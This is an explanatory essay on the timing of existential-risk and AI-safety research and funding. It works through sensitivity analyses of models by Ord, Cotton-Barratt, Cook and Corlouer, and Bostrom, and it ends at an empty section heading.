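# When to do existential-risk research: how far the conclusions depend on the inputs

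## The timing question and what a robust answer would be

Existential risks are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People who try to reduce them have to decide when to work as well as what to work on, and since 2014 philosophers and analysts have built several models of this timing question. Most of the models concern transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation. Many authors use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for much the same threshold. The arrival of transformative AI acts as a deadline, because safety work that pays off afterwards probably comes too late. Nobody knows when that deadline is, and several of the models' other inputs are also unknown, so it matters how much their advice would change if the guesses were wrong.

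Suppose a researcher has ten working years to give and a funder has $10 million. The researcher can do direct work, which reduces the risk itself, such as designing a test that catches an AI system deceiving its users. Or she can do field-building, such as running a programme that trains twenty people to design such tests later. The funder can pay for either now, or invest the money and decide in 2035. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, spending early makes it more likely that enough research will exist if AGI comes soon, while saving earns a return that pays for more research in total. The options overlap somewhat. The research group Forethought points out in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that direct work aimed at an early arrival also trains a research community that can turn to other problems if AI comes late.

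When to do safety research is a different question from when to build or release advanced AI. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models how long people alive today should want to delay a launch, given that waiting makes it safer but ordinary causes kill about 170,000 people a day. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in his basic model is 9.4 years. With a starting risk of 20%, it is about eight months. Bostrom treats the pace of safety progress as an input and varies it from zero to 99% a year. A researcher planning her career is trying to change that pace, and mostly has to accept a launch date that other people set. Bostrom also counts only the interests of existing people and leaves the calculation for future generations, where existential risk matters most, to later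 work.

### Ord's five effects

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described, without equations, five effects that make an hour of work worth more or less depending on when it is done.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness about which work will matter. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn that AI was not the main risk, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If she had started later, she would have seen the problem more clearly. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

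The other effects are reasons to start soon, though mostly for particular kinds of work. Course setting means discovering that a movement is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which helps more the sooner it happens; Ord counted his own essay as an example. Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. A degree taken early leaves more years to use it, and an organisation that lowers its risk of collapse early benefits for longer. Growth is labour that produces more labour. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected such growth to level off once the most easily reached people had joined, and warned that a movement growing too fast might lose its values or collapse.

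The last effect is serial depth. Some research has to be done one step at a time, so adding researchers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come first and direct work later, leaving enough time for work that has to be done in sequence. Money and political influence are worth building up early because their owners can direct them to whatever turns out to matter. Ord allowed some early research to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect, or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold its members, but he justified all of it by its effect on later capacity. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who only talk about research attract others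 who like to talk about research. If that is right, a field-builder needs a fair amount of direct work to build around, and the two stages are harder to separate than Ord's ordering suggests.

The conclusion also rested on a long deadline. Ord took it from a survey of 174 experts, whose median year for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of top researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. In his growth example, one hour of work returns a hundred. Spread over 30 years, that is growth of about 17% a year. Ord's own median in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, is 2038, which leaves roughly twelve years. At the same growth rate, one hour returns about six hours over twelve years and about two over five. The expected year has barely moved since 2014, but much of the time for compounding has gone. Nearsightedness also weakens as the deadline gets closer,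 so the same five effects can support quite different advice at different dates.

A median also leaves out most of what a planner needs. A timeline distribution gives the probability that transformative AI will arrive in each year. It might, for example, give a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than a century. Ord applies his own distribution to writing a book, which needs about five years to have any effect. With a one-in-five chance that AI arrives before then, the book has 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

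The spread of possible dates led Ord to qualify his conclusion. In a postscript to the 2014 essay, he credited his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt with a major additional reason for early direct work, based on diminishing returns. The first person to check a safety test might find half its flaws, and the next person half of what remains. Similarly, one more researcher adds more if AI arrives early, when few people will have worked on the problem, than if it arrives late, after a much larger field has had decades to work on it. Direct work now is therefore a hedge against early arrival, and it can deserve more effort than the probability of early arrival alone would suggest. Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned this argument into a formal model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. A commenter on the EA Forum had made much the same argument the day after Ord posted his essay there.

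In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the Forum, brought the essay back to readers' attention and asked whether the past decade's division of effort had been right. One reader favoured more community growth and less research, arguing that the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand. This is one person's judgement, but it shows that the question was still open after a good part of Ord's 25 to 35 years had passed.

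### Sensitivity, and the cost of being wrong

An input can matter to a timing model in several ways, and people who call a result "sensitive" often don't say which they mean. In *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2023) distinguish between testing how much an uncertain input changes the outcome of an epidemic, such as the number of cases, and testing whether it changes which intervention works better. A health agency can be badly wrong about the number of cases and still pick the right vaccine policy.

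The researcher's choice works the same way. Suppose a year of recruiting now yields three researcher-years of direct work a decade from now, or nothing if transformative AI arrives before then. A year of direct work now yields one researcher-year in either case. Let q be the chance that transformative AI is more than ten years away. Recruiting is worth 3q expected researcher-years and direct work is worth 1. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the value of recruiting drops from 2.7 to 1.5, but recruiting is still the better choice. Direct work is better only when q is below one third.

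The best policy reverses more sharply in Bostrom's launch model. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give "launch as soon as possible" as the best policy if future years of life count in full, but never launching is best if those years are discounted at 3% a year.

The loss from a reversal can be small, though. At q = 0.3 recruiting is worth 0.9, so a researcher who recruits when she should have done direct work loses 10% of the value, compared with 70% at q = 0.1. To decide whether to worry about the input, she needs to know the size of the loss as well as the point where the ranking flips.

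A funder usually faces a sliding scale instead of an either/or choice, and there the best point on the scale can move a long way at little cost. Suppose a share x of the budget goes to work that helps only if AI comes early, and the rest to work that helps only if it comes late. Let p be the chance of an early arrival, and let returns diminish as a square root, so that four times the money does twice the good. The expected value is

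V = p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x)

and it is highest where the last dollar does equal good on both sides, at x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). If all research turned out half as productive, V would halve and the best split would stay where it was. A change in p does move the split. The table compares two funders, one who chose 31% because she believed p was 0.4, and one who simply divided the money evenly.

| True chance of early arrival | Best share for early work | Loss at a 31% share | Loss at an even split |
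|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 26% | 14% |

If the true value is 0.5 rather than 0.4, the first funder should have put 50% into early work instead of 31%, but this error loses her only 2% of the achievable value. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum, because value changes little near the best choice. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, showed how general the pattern is when people choose a point on a continuum, and remarked that researchers had already rediscovered it, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times." The loss is small only near the best choice, and a funder who is sure of the wrong scenario loses much more, as the bottom row of the table shows.

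Published spending models show a similar pattern. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, found that the best spending rate ranged from about 5% to 35% of capital a year, depending on the inputs. Yet the best schedule was usually only 5 to 15% better than a default of spending what the capital earns. Large errors of belief lead to larger losses. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates that a funder who moves from near certainty in a medium timeline to near certainty in a short one, and changes the schedule to match, gains 40%.

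A 2% loss is not necessarily small. If the total is humanity's chance of surviving, 2% of it is worth a good deal of money, and it makes sense to compare the loss with the cost of better information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the *expected value of partial perfect information* as the most that a decision-maker could expect to gain from further research on one input. If the funder thinks p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, learning which would raise the expected value by 2%. If the candidates are 0.2 and 0.8, it would raise it by 17%. The same input can therefore be hardly worth studying for one funder but well worth it for another who is less sure about its value.

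A recommendation is robust to the extent that it stays good across the inputs and models that remain plausible. In the table, the even split is optimal in only one row, but it never loses more than 14%, while the split that the first funder tuned to her best guess loses up to 26%. A cautious funder might well prefer the even split. That limit on losses depends on the assumption of square-root returns, however. If returns did not diminish at all, it would be best to put everything on the more likely scenario, and at p = 0.8 the even split would lose 37.5% instead of 14%. A funder who varied only the probabilities would miss this, so a claim of robustness has to cover the shape of the model as well as its inputs.

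## A two-scenario model and the estimates that reverse its answer

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model has two scenarios and is small enough to work through by hand. In "AI-soon", people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, that is, by 2035. In "AI-later", they first face it in the 50 years after that. He ignores later arrivals because present work probably matters less to them. The 20-year line is his rough judgement of where the sensible strategies start to differ, and he lets readers move it.

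The model compares aiming one more unit of safety work, such as a researcher-year, at each scenario. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked what AI-soon work would look like, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, finding ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case a system could learn them. He added that this work could be worth trying even though it might all turn out to be useless. AI-later work has more room for slow investments, such as encouraging people to take up careers in AI safety.

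### Why extra work is worth less when the total is large

In an earlier blog post, Cotton-Barratt worked out how fast returns should diminish on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. He assumes that a problem has some difficulty D. Once people have put D units of work into it they have solved it, and before that they have nothing. He has in mind cases where D is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, so that no range from X to 10X has more than about a 30% chance of containing it. A simple way to write down this ignorance is to pick a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y, and to give every doubling in between the same probability. The chance that z units of work will be enough is then

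P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If a problem might need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, a total of 100 gives a 25% chance of success, 1,000 gives 50%, and 10,000 gives 75%. The slope of the curve at a total of z is 1/(z × ln(y/x)), where x and y are the lower and upper ends of the range. So one more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success when the total is 100, but only 0.011 when it is 1,000.

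The value of our researcher's extra year depends on the total work done by the deadline. Other people will keep working whatever she does, so her year raises that total from r to r + 1, and its value is proportional to 1/r. If AI comes soon, r will be small because there will have been little time to build it up. This is one of Cotton-Barratt's two main reasons for working on a scenario that most people think unlikely. The other is that nearsightedness does less harm when the deadline is close.

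The 1/r rule doesn't depend much on the exact curve. Cotton-Barratt gets the same term from a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases. But the rule fails if the problem is known to need some minimum amount of work. Suppose a safe system needs at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, and researchers can complete only 300 if AI comes soon. An extra researcher-year then achieves nothing in that scenario, however few people are working on it.

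### One model for direct value and one for growth

In the first model, today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. Write S for the AI-soon problem and L for AI-later. For each, p is the probability of having to face it and r is the total work it will have received by the deadline. The remaining term, n, is the relevance of work done now compared with work done close to the deadline, so it carries the nearsightedness discount. A unit of work is worth p × n / r, and dividing one scenario by the other gives

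v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 favours AI-soon work. The full version also has a term for how widely each problem's difficulty might range. Cotton-Barratt drops this term because it is rarely large. Even if one problem's difficulty ranged over six orders of magnitude and the other's over three, the term would change the result only by a factor of two.

The second model goes to the opposite extreme, where work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. If someone raises the amount of work ever done on a problem by 1%, it stays 1% higher than it would have been. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same to the chance of success whether the final total is 1,000 or 10,000, so future resources drop out of the comparison. What counts is how much work it takes to get the extra 1%, and that depends on h, the work done so far.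 If AI-soon has had 100 researcher-years and AI-later 300, one more year adds 1% to the first and a third of a percent to the second. The relevance term disappears too, leaving

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Cotton-Barratt did not think either model was realistic. He chose them to err in different directions, and said the second model's assumption of steady, self-sustaining growth biases it towards AI-later. He also treated the two fields as independent, although work on one probably stimulates the other, and he was unsure which way that affected the result.

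### What the estimates give

For the inputs he asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He got eight estimates of the probability ratio, after a discussion, with a median of 0.22 and a range from 0.17 to 1.7. A ratio of 0.22 means that if AI arrives within the 70 years, it has an 18% chance of arriving in the first 20. The other inputs had five estimates each, without discussion:

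- relevance, soon to later: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3
- total resources, later to soon: 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30
- past work, later to soon: 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10

At the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on AI-soon is worth about three times as much as extra work on AI-later. The second model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on AI-later is worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work on AI-soon. Both models use the same probability ratio, and switching between them reverses the answer without changing any estimate.

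The 3.3-fold advantage applies to the next unit of work, so it is no reason to abandon AI-later work. As people move into AI-soon work, r(S) rises and the advantage shrinks. If the AI-later total stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI-soon total had slightly more than tripled.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the models. If the two kinds of value add up, a unit of AI-later work with a direct value of 1 and a growth value of k is worth 1 + k in total. The same unit spent on AI-soon is worth 3.3 + 0.66k. The two are equal when k is about 6.8, so AI-later work is worth more only if the further work it attracts is worth roughly seven times the work itself. Ord's guess of a hundred later hours for each early hour of movement-building would easily exceed that ratio, but an ordinary research paper might not. This fits Cotton-Barratt's advice that people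 working on AI-later should design their work largely to attract attention and more work.

### Changing one estimate at a time

The table sets each input to the lowest and then the highest estimate that Cotton-Barratt received, while the others stay at their medians. The last column gives the input value at which the two scenarios tie.

| Model and input | Median | Result at lowest estimate | Result at highest estimate | Break-even value |
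|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 2.6 | 25.5 | 0.07 |
| First: relevance, soon to later | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 0.45 |
| First: resources, later to soon | 10 | 0.46 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Second: probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.33 |
| Second: past work, later to soon | 3 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

In the first model, the resource ratio is the only input that can reverse the answer by itself. Four of the five estimates are well above the break-even value of 3, but at 1.4 the result is 0.46, which makes AI-later work worth about twice as much. The ratio is hard to rely on because it is a guess about how much governments, companies and other donors will spend over 70 years. It also depends on which work counts towards which scenario, and Cotton-Barratt said on LessWrong that he had deliberately avoided taking a position on exactly which work is appropriate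 for AI-soon. Some of the spread from 1.4 to 30 may come from people assigning the same research to different scenarios.

The resource ratio is also easy to miscalculate, because the model uses the average of 1/r, which is different from 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose someone expects 100 units of work if AI comes soon, and thinks 200 and 1,800 units equally likely if it comes later. The average of 1/200 and 1/1,800 is 1/360, so the correct ratio is 3.6. Using the average of 200 and 1,800, which is 1,000, would give a ratio of ten. Accounting correctly for uncertainty about the later total therefore lowers the first model's result from 3.3 to 1.2.

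The probability ratio seems to matter little in the first model, partly because the estimates were so close together. At least half of the eight lie between 0.17 and 0.22, and the discussion beforehand may have helped bring them closer. The break-even ratio is about 0.07, which corresponds to a 6% chance that AI comes in the first 20 years, given that it comes within the 70 years. Someone who put that chance at 1% would get a result of 0.15, which favors working on AI-later. Tests that vary one input at a time miss any reversal outside the range tested.

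The second model is more fragile, since either of its inputs can reverse its result. Two of the five estimates for past work, 6.5 and 10, are above the break-even value of 4.5. Terms that Cotton-Barratt left out for simplicity could also reverse the result. The full model compares how fast the two fields grow, and if AI-soon work grew just over one and a half times as fast as the other field, the result would rise from 0.66 to above 1. The factor of two that he allowed for the range of difficulty could also raise it above 1. Neither change is large enough to reverse the first model's result of 3.3.

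Changing several inputs at once widens the range of results. With every estimate at its lowest, the first model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, and with every estimate at its highest it gives 153. Probably nobody held either set of views, but less extreme estimates can also change the answer. A relevance ratio of 0.5 and a resource ratio of 5, with the median probability, give 0.55. Cotton-Barratt lists the estimates by input and not by person, so readers cannot work out what each colleague's estimates imply. He did say that the estimates varied so much that replacing one person's numbers with another's might turn a clear preference for AI-soon work into an equally clear preference for AI-later work.

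How quickly returns diminish matters about as much as any of these numbers, and he warned in an appendix that a different rate could substantially affect the conclusions. If success grew with the square root of total work, a resource ratio of 10 would count only as √10, or 3.2, and the first model would give 1.04, practically a tie. With no diminishing returns, the resource term would drop out and the result would be 0.33. A reader who accepts every median estimate can still reach either conclusion, depending on the rate they assume.

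Cotton-Barratt thought the models gave solid reason to believe that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. This conclusion holds up fairly well, since even the extreme combination gives a factor of 153, which is only about two orders of magnitude. He also thought the models weakly favoured more attention to AI-soon. That conclusion is much less secure, because it depends on giving the first model more weight than the second.

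He had a separate reason for leaning that way. People hate looking silly, and if AI doesn't come soon, someone who spent twenty years preparing for it will seem to have wasted them, even if the bet was a good one. He therefore expected too few people to make that bet. But he acknowledged that people's preference for close, concrete problems could have the opposite effect, and he offered no data on which tendency is stronger.

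His colleagues' disagreement suggested that better estimates might be worth paying for, and he went on to seek them with a recommended grant of $119,670. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes a plan to estimate nearsightedness from past predictions about how to deal with coming challenges, take other inputs from existing work and from experts, and combine everything into a joint probability distribution. By September 2016 he had concluded that the model also needed to separate futures where one actor uses AI to gain a decisive advantage from futures where nobody does. That would make the model more realistic but add more quantities to guess.

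### The same sum with a probability from 2026

The 2015 probabilities are out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it will come by 2050. If 2050 is the dividing line between soon and later, the probability ratio is about 1.

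As an illustration, with a probability ratio of 1 and the other medians unchanged, the first model gives 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the second gives 1 × 3 = 3. Both now favour AI-soon, so the choice of model no longer reverses the answer. No single estimate from the 2015 lists reverses it either, although the second model gives a tie if the past-work ratio is 1. The probability ratio looked like the least troublesome input in the first model, but moving it outside the range of most of the original estimates is enough to make the two models agree.

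But the other medians have surely moved too, perhaps in the opposite direction. More people work on AI-soon when they expect AI soon. If AI-soon has by now received more work than AI-later, the past-work ratio is below 1 and the second model favours AI-later again.

The survey's dates may also be too late. Its definition of AGI is demanding: the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Similar forecasters have also underestimated recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that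 AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their estimate puts the probability ratio well above 1.

If they are right, a line at 2050 is no longer much use for deciding what to do in 2027, because it puts next year and 2049 in the same category. Forethought instead compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It also estimates how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, a factor that Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out. On a scale where 1 is a near-best future, one of the note's two estimators put this at 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other put it at 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ four- to fivefold, but both imply that preventing a takeover is worth more in the 2035 scenario, by 29% on the first set of numbers and 54% on the second.

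A factor of that size would not overturn a result of 3.3, but it could decide a closer comparison. The authors write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rank the short timeline highest.

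## A spending-schedule model and its published sensitivity tests

Cotton-Barratt's models compare one extra unit of work in two scenarios. A funder also has to decide how much to spend this year, how much to keep, and what to do in later years if AGI still hasn't arrived. Cook and Corlouer built their 2022 model to work out a schedule for these decisions. It has around 40 inputs, and their published tests show what happens when some of them change.

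In the model, a single funder controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has earmarked for AI risk. Each year she can spend on research, spend on influence, or save. Research includes safety knowledge and the people who can use it. Influence is the ability to affect how companies develop AI, through personal contacts or law.

### From money to a chance of success

M is the funder's money, R is the stock of research and I is the stock of influence. A prime means the change per year.

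M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^a · R^b − uR

I′ = c · y^g · I^h − vI

The funder earns r on her savings and spends x on research and y on influence. Both stocks grow with spending and lose some of their value every year, research because it goes out of date and influence because the companies she has influence over may fall behind. The two stocks combine into preparedness, S, which sets the chance Q that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

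S = (w · R^s + (1 − w) · I^s)^(1/s)

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

Q follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first, steepest at 50% and flat again near certainty. S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so she picks the schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the timeline distribution and d is a yearly discount for other disasters that would make the work pointless. U is an average of the chance of success over all possible arrival dates, with later dates counting for less.

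| Symbol | Meaning | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| M | Money at the start | $4 billion |
| r | Yearly growth of money | 20%, falling towards 8.5% |
| a, g | Returns to a year's spending on research and on influence | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| b, h | Effect of the existing stock on what new spending buys | 0 and 0.3 |
| u, v | Yearly loss of research and of influence | 3% and 25% |
| c | Influence per dollar, with 2015 as 1 | 0.6 in 2022, falling towards 0.02 |
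| w | Weight on research | 0.6 |
| s | How easily research and influence replace each other | 0.3 |
| k | Steepness of the success curve | 0.05 to 0.2, depending on difficulty |
| d | Discount | 2% a year |

The values are Cook's guesses. He spent at least five minutes thinking about each, and sometimes no more.

Returns diminish steeply with these values. If money is in millions of dollars, doubling research spending in a year from $200 million to $400 million raises the amount added to the stock from 4.9 units to only 6.0. Influence decays faster than research, with a half-life of 2.8 years, and Cook and Corlouer expect it to eventually be 50 times as expensive as in 2015 because more groups will compete for it.

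Money left over when AGI arrives adds nothing to U, which is a reason to spend fast. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* instead assigns it a value equal to the logarithm of the funder's remaining capital. An earlier version without this term also favoured faster spending under shorter timelines, but under its schedule the funder spent a much larger share of the budget each decade. The advice to spend faster under shorter timelines therefore seems more reliable than the percentages.

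### Timelines and difficulty together

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three timelines, with median AGI arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. Each unit of preparedness also raises the chance of success by less in the harder cases. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030 and how much better the best schedule is than spending a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

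| Difficulty | Rate, 2030 median | Rate, 2040 median | Rate, 2050 median | Gain, 2030 median | Gain, 2040 median | Gain, 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% | 37.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% | 39.3% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% | 12.3% | 5.85% | 1.55% |

Longer timelines lower the recommended spending rate at every level of difficulty, but whether greater difficulty raises or lowers the rate depends on when AGI is likely to arrive. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, a funder who comes to think that safety is hard instead of easy should raise her rate from 25% to 35%. If the median is 2050, the same change of mind should lead her to cut it from 15% to 5 or 6.5%.

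The shape of the success curve probably explains this. In the easy case the chance of success starts at 25%, and 30 more units of preparedness raise it to 99%. Another 30 units add almost nothing. In the hard case the first 30 units only raise the chance from 4% to 16%, but the next 30 raise it to 46%. Extra preparedness in the hard case therefore helps more once there is already a lot of it. A funder with decades to go can save, let her money grow, and buy enough preparedness to reach the steep part of the curve. With a 2030 median for AGI she probably doesn't have time for that, and has to spend heavily at once to get anywhere near the steep part before AGI arrives. In the easy case she has less to gain from concentrating her effort, and can hold some money back in case AGI comes late.

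The rates are approximate, and the essay isn't quite consistent about them. For hard safety and a 2050 median, it gives about 5% in one place and 6.5% in another. A third passage implies 6% for 2040 and 9% for 2050, which would reverse the order of those two cases. But all these figures are far below 35%, so the interaction holds whichever passage is right.

The gains in the table aren't proportional to the best spending rates. With a 2030 median and hard safety, the best rate is almost nine times the constant 4% but improves the result by only 12.3%. With a 2050 median and easy safety, the best rate is less than four times the constant rate, but the gain is nearly the same, at 11.8%. In the first case, even very heavy spending leaves the chance of success low in the years when AGI is most likely to arrive. When safety is hard and AGI is distant, 4% is already close to the best rate, so switching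 to the best rate improves the result by only 1.55%.

Cook and Corlouer describe these gains as lower bounds within the model, partly because their solver may have missed better schedules. There are other reasons not to rely on the exact figures. One passage puts the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30%, twice the figure in their table. They also report that with hard safety and a 2030 median, the best schedule beats their default of spending only what the capital earns by 15%. Together with the 12.3% in the table, this implies that a funder who ought to spend 35% a year would do slightly worse by spending her investment returns, which start at 20%, than by spending 4%. The S-shaped curve may create two good strategies, one for an early arrival and one for a late one, with a bad compromise between them. Alternatively, the two comparisons may come from different runs,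 or the solver may have stopped short of the best schedule.

Cook's study of mistaken timelines, published two months later, gives some support to the first possibility. The largest losses come when safety is hard and the funder is wrongly confident that AGI is near. That makes sense, because she spends the money she would have needed to reach the steep part of the curve. In the hard case, spending too fast can do more harm than spending too slowly, even though the highest spending rate in the grid is for a hard problem. A funder who is unsure of the timeline therefore has a reason to stay well below 35%. Changing her credence in a short timeline by less than ten percentage points brings little or no gain.

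A rate of 35% would also have been hard to carry out, because it means spending about $1.4 billion in the first year. The two large funders Cook and Corlouer looked at, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, had given about $110 million between them over roughly a year. By the model's formula, nearly 13 times the money would produce a little over twice as much research. The formula doesn't limit how many grants the staff can assess or how many good projects exist to fund. Cook and Corlouer mention both bottlenecks and think they may ease as grantmakers start new projects, but their model keeps the returns to spending the same in every year. If returns are going to improve, the best rate for the first few years is lower than the grid suggests.

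The columns still cover the range of expert opinion if we count years from the present instead of using the dates. In 2022, the columns' medians were 8, 18 and 28 years away. Ord's median is now about 12 years away, between the first two columns, and the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median is about 24 years away, between the last two. With medium difficulty, moving from the first column to the second cuts the rate from 30% to 12%, so a disagreement of this size would matter a great deal to a funder's budget.

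### Changing one input at a time

Cook and Corlouer then varied other inputs one at a time. The best spending rate changes with the discount rate, diminishing returns, starting money, the way research builds on itself, and how easily research and influence can substitute for each other. For most of these inputs, they show the new schedule but not how much a funder would lose by keeping the old one. Slower growth of the movement's money also lowers the best rate.

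The sensitivity tests used discount rates of 0.5, 2 and 5% a year, and higher rates led to more spending now. A success in 2050 is worth 90% as much as one in 2030 at a rate of 0.5%, 67% as much at 2%, and 37% as much at 5%. In the formula for U, the discount only multiplies the timeline distribution, so raising it changes the schedule exactly as moving probability from late years to early ones would. If two funders disagree about both the discount and the timeline, their differences may cancel out. The model leaves out research by outsiders, so a user can also raise the discount to allow for the chance that somebody else solves the problem first.

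Weaker diminishing returns also speed up spending, because they make heavy early spending less wasteful. The tests set the research exponent a to 0.15, 0.3 or 0.45, and the influence exponent g to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Ten times the research budget buys 1.4 times as much research when a is 0.15, twice as much at 0.3 and 2.8 times as much at 0.45. But raising the exponent also increases how much research a given budget buys. With money in millions, $200 million buys 2.2 units of research at 0.15 and 10.9 units at 0.45. Unless the user rescales the success curve, the funder gets far more for every dollar at 0.45, which could explain part of the faster spending. The economist Phil Trammell found a related problem with units in the optional part of the model that covers last-minute spending. Cook replied that the main results don't use that part.

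Next they varied b, which is zero by default and controls whether past research makes new research cheaper or more expensive. At 0.5, doubling the stock of past research lets each dollar buy 41% more, as when a field has broken its problem into pieces that many people can work on at once (parallel research). At −0.5, doubling the stock makes each dollar buy 29% less, as when progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve (serial research). Both changes raised the spending rate. The researchers had expected this for parallel research but not for serial research, and left the explanation for later work.

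Testing only one of the two values would have been misleading, because a reader would naturally have assumed that the opposite change would slow spending down. The model doesn't contain Ord's argument that work with many steps has to start early, although the serial result seems to agree with it. The model's equations set no minimum duration for research and only make new work more expensive as past work accumulates.

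Substitutability affects what the funder buys as well as how fast she spends. Suppose she has 40 units of research and 10 of influence. If they are perfect substitutes (s = 1), preparedness is 28, and doubling her influence raises it by 14%. If they are very poor substitutes (s = −10), preparedness is 11, and doubling her influence doubles it, while adding research has almost no effect. Cook and Corlouer start the funder with much more research than influence, after weighting, so if the two are poor substitutes, she has to spend heavily on influence to catch up. If they are perfect substitutes, she spends nearly everything on research, which is cheaper and lasts longer. In the main grid the split is roughly even, but Cook and Corlouer warn that other assumptions about diminishing returns could easily change this split.

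Some inputs change the payoff but not the best schedule. Examples are the chance that AGI will go well whatever the funder does and the chance that it will go badly whatever she does. Suppose the best schedule raises the chance of success from 30% to 35%, a gain of about 17%. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that success is certain and a 25% chance that failure is certain, so her spending affects the outcome only half the time. The chance of success then goes from 40% to 42.5%, a gain of about 6%. The best schedule is the same in both cases, because adding fixed outcomes changes the value of every schedule without changing their order. People can therefore disagree about how likely humanity is to survive, and so about how much a better schedule is worth, but still agree on the spending rate if they agree about the cases where spending makes a difference.

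Testing one input at a time misses some combinations that reverse the usual effect of timelines. Cook and Corlouer found one case where the median is 2030 but the funder should still save in case AGI arrives late. In that case the discount rate is 0.5%, the chance of success is only 0.1% if AGI came at once, and research can largely replace influence. She has nearly nothing to gain from the early years, and a lot to gain if she has decades to prepare. In another case the median is 2050 but she should spend fast now, because research can't easily replace influence and influence is getting more expensive. A funder who knows only her timeline therefore can't be sure whether to save or spend fast.

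They didn't publish a similar test for the yearly losses of research and influence, which are among the least certain inputs. Cook's 90% range for the half-life of influence runs from about twelve weeks to almost five years. If influence halves every twelve weeks, it makes little sense to buy much of it years before AGI arrives.

His 3% annual loss rate for research also looks low given his own reasoning. He guessed that 1 to 30% of current research on large language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, which implies a loss of 4 to 16% a year over the 28 years from 2022. He seems to have divided by 38 years by mistake, which brings the lower end close to 3%. At 3% a year, 43% of the research would still be useful in 2050. Not all safety research is about language models, so this isn't necessarily a contradiction, but a reader who thinks most of it is should probably use a higher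 rate.

### When half the money disappeared

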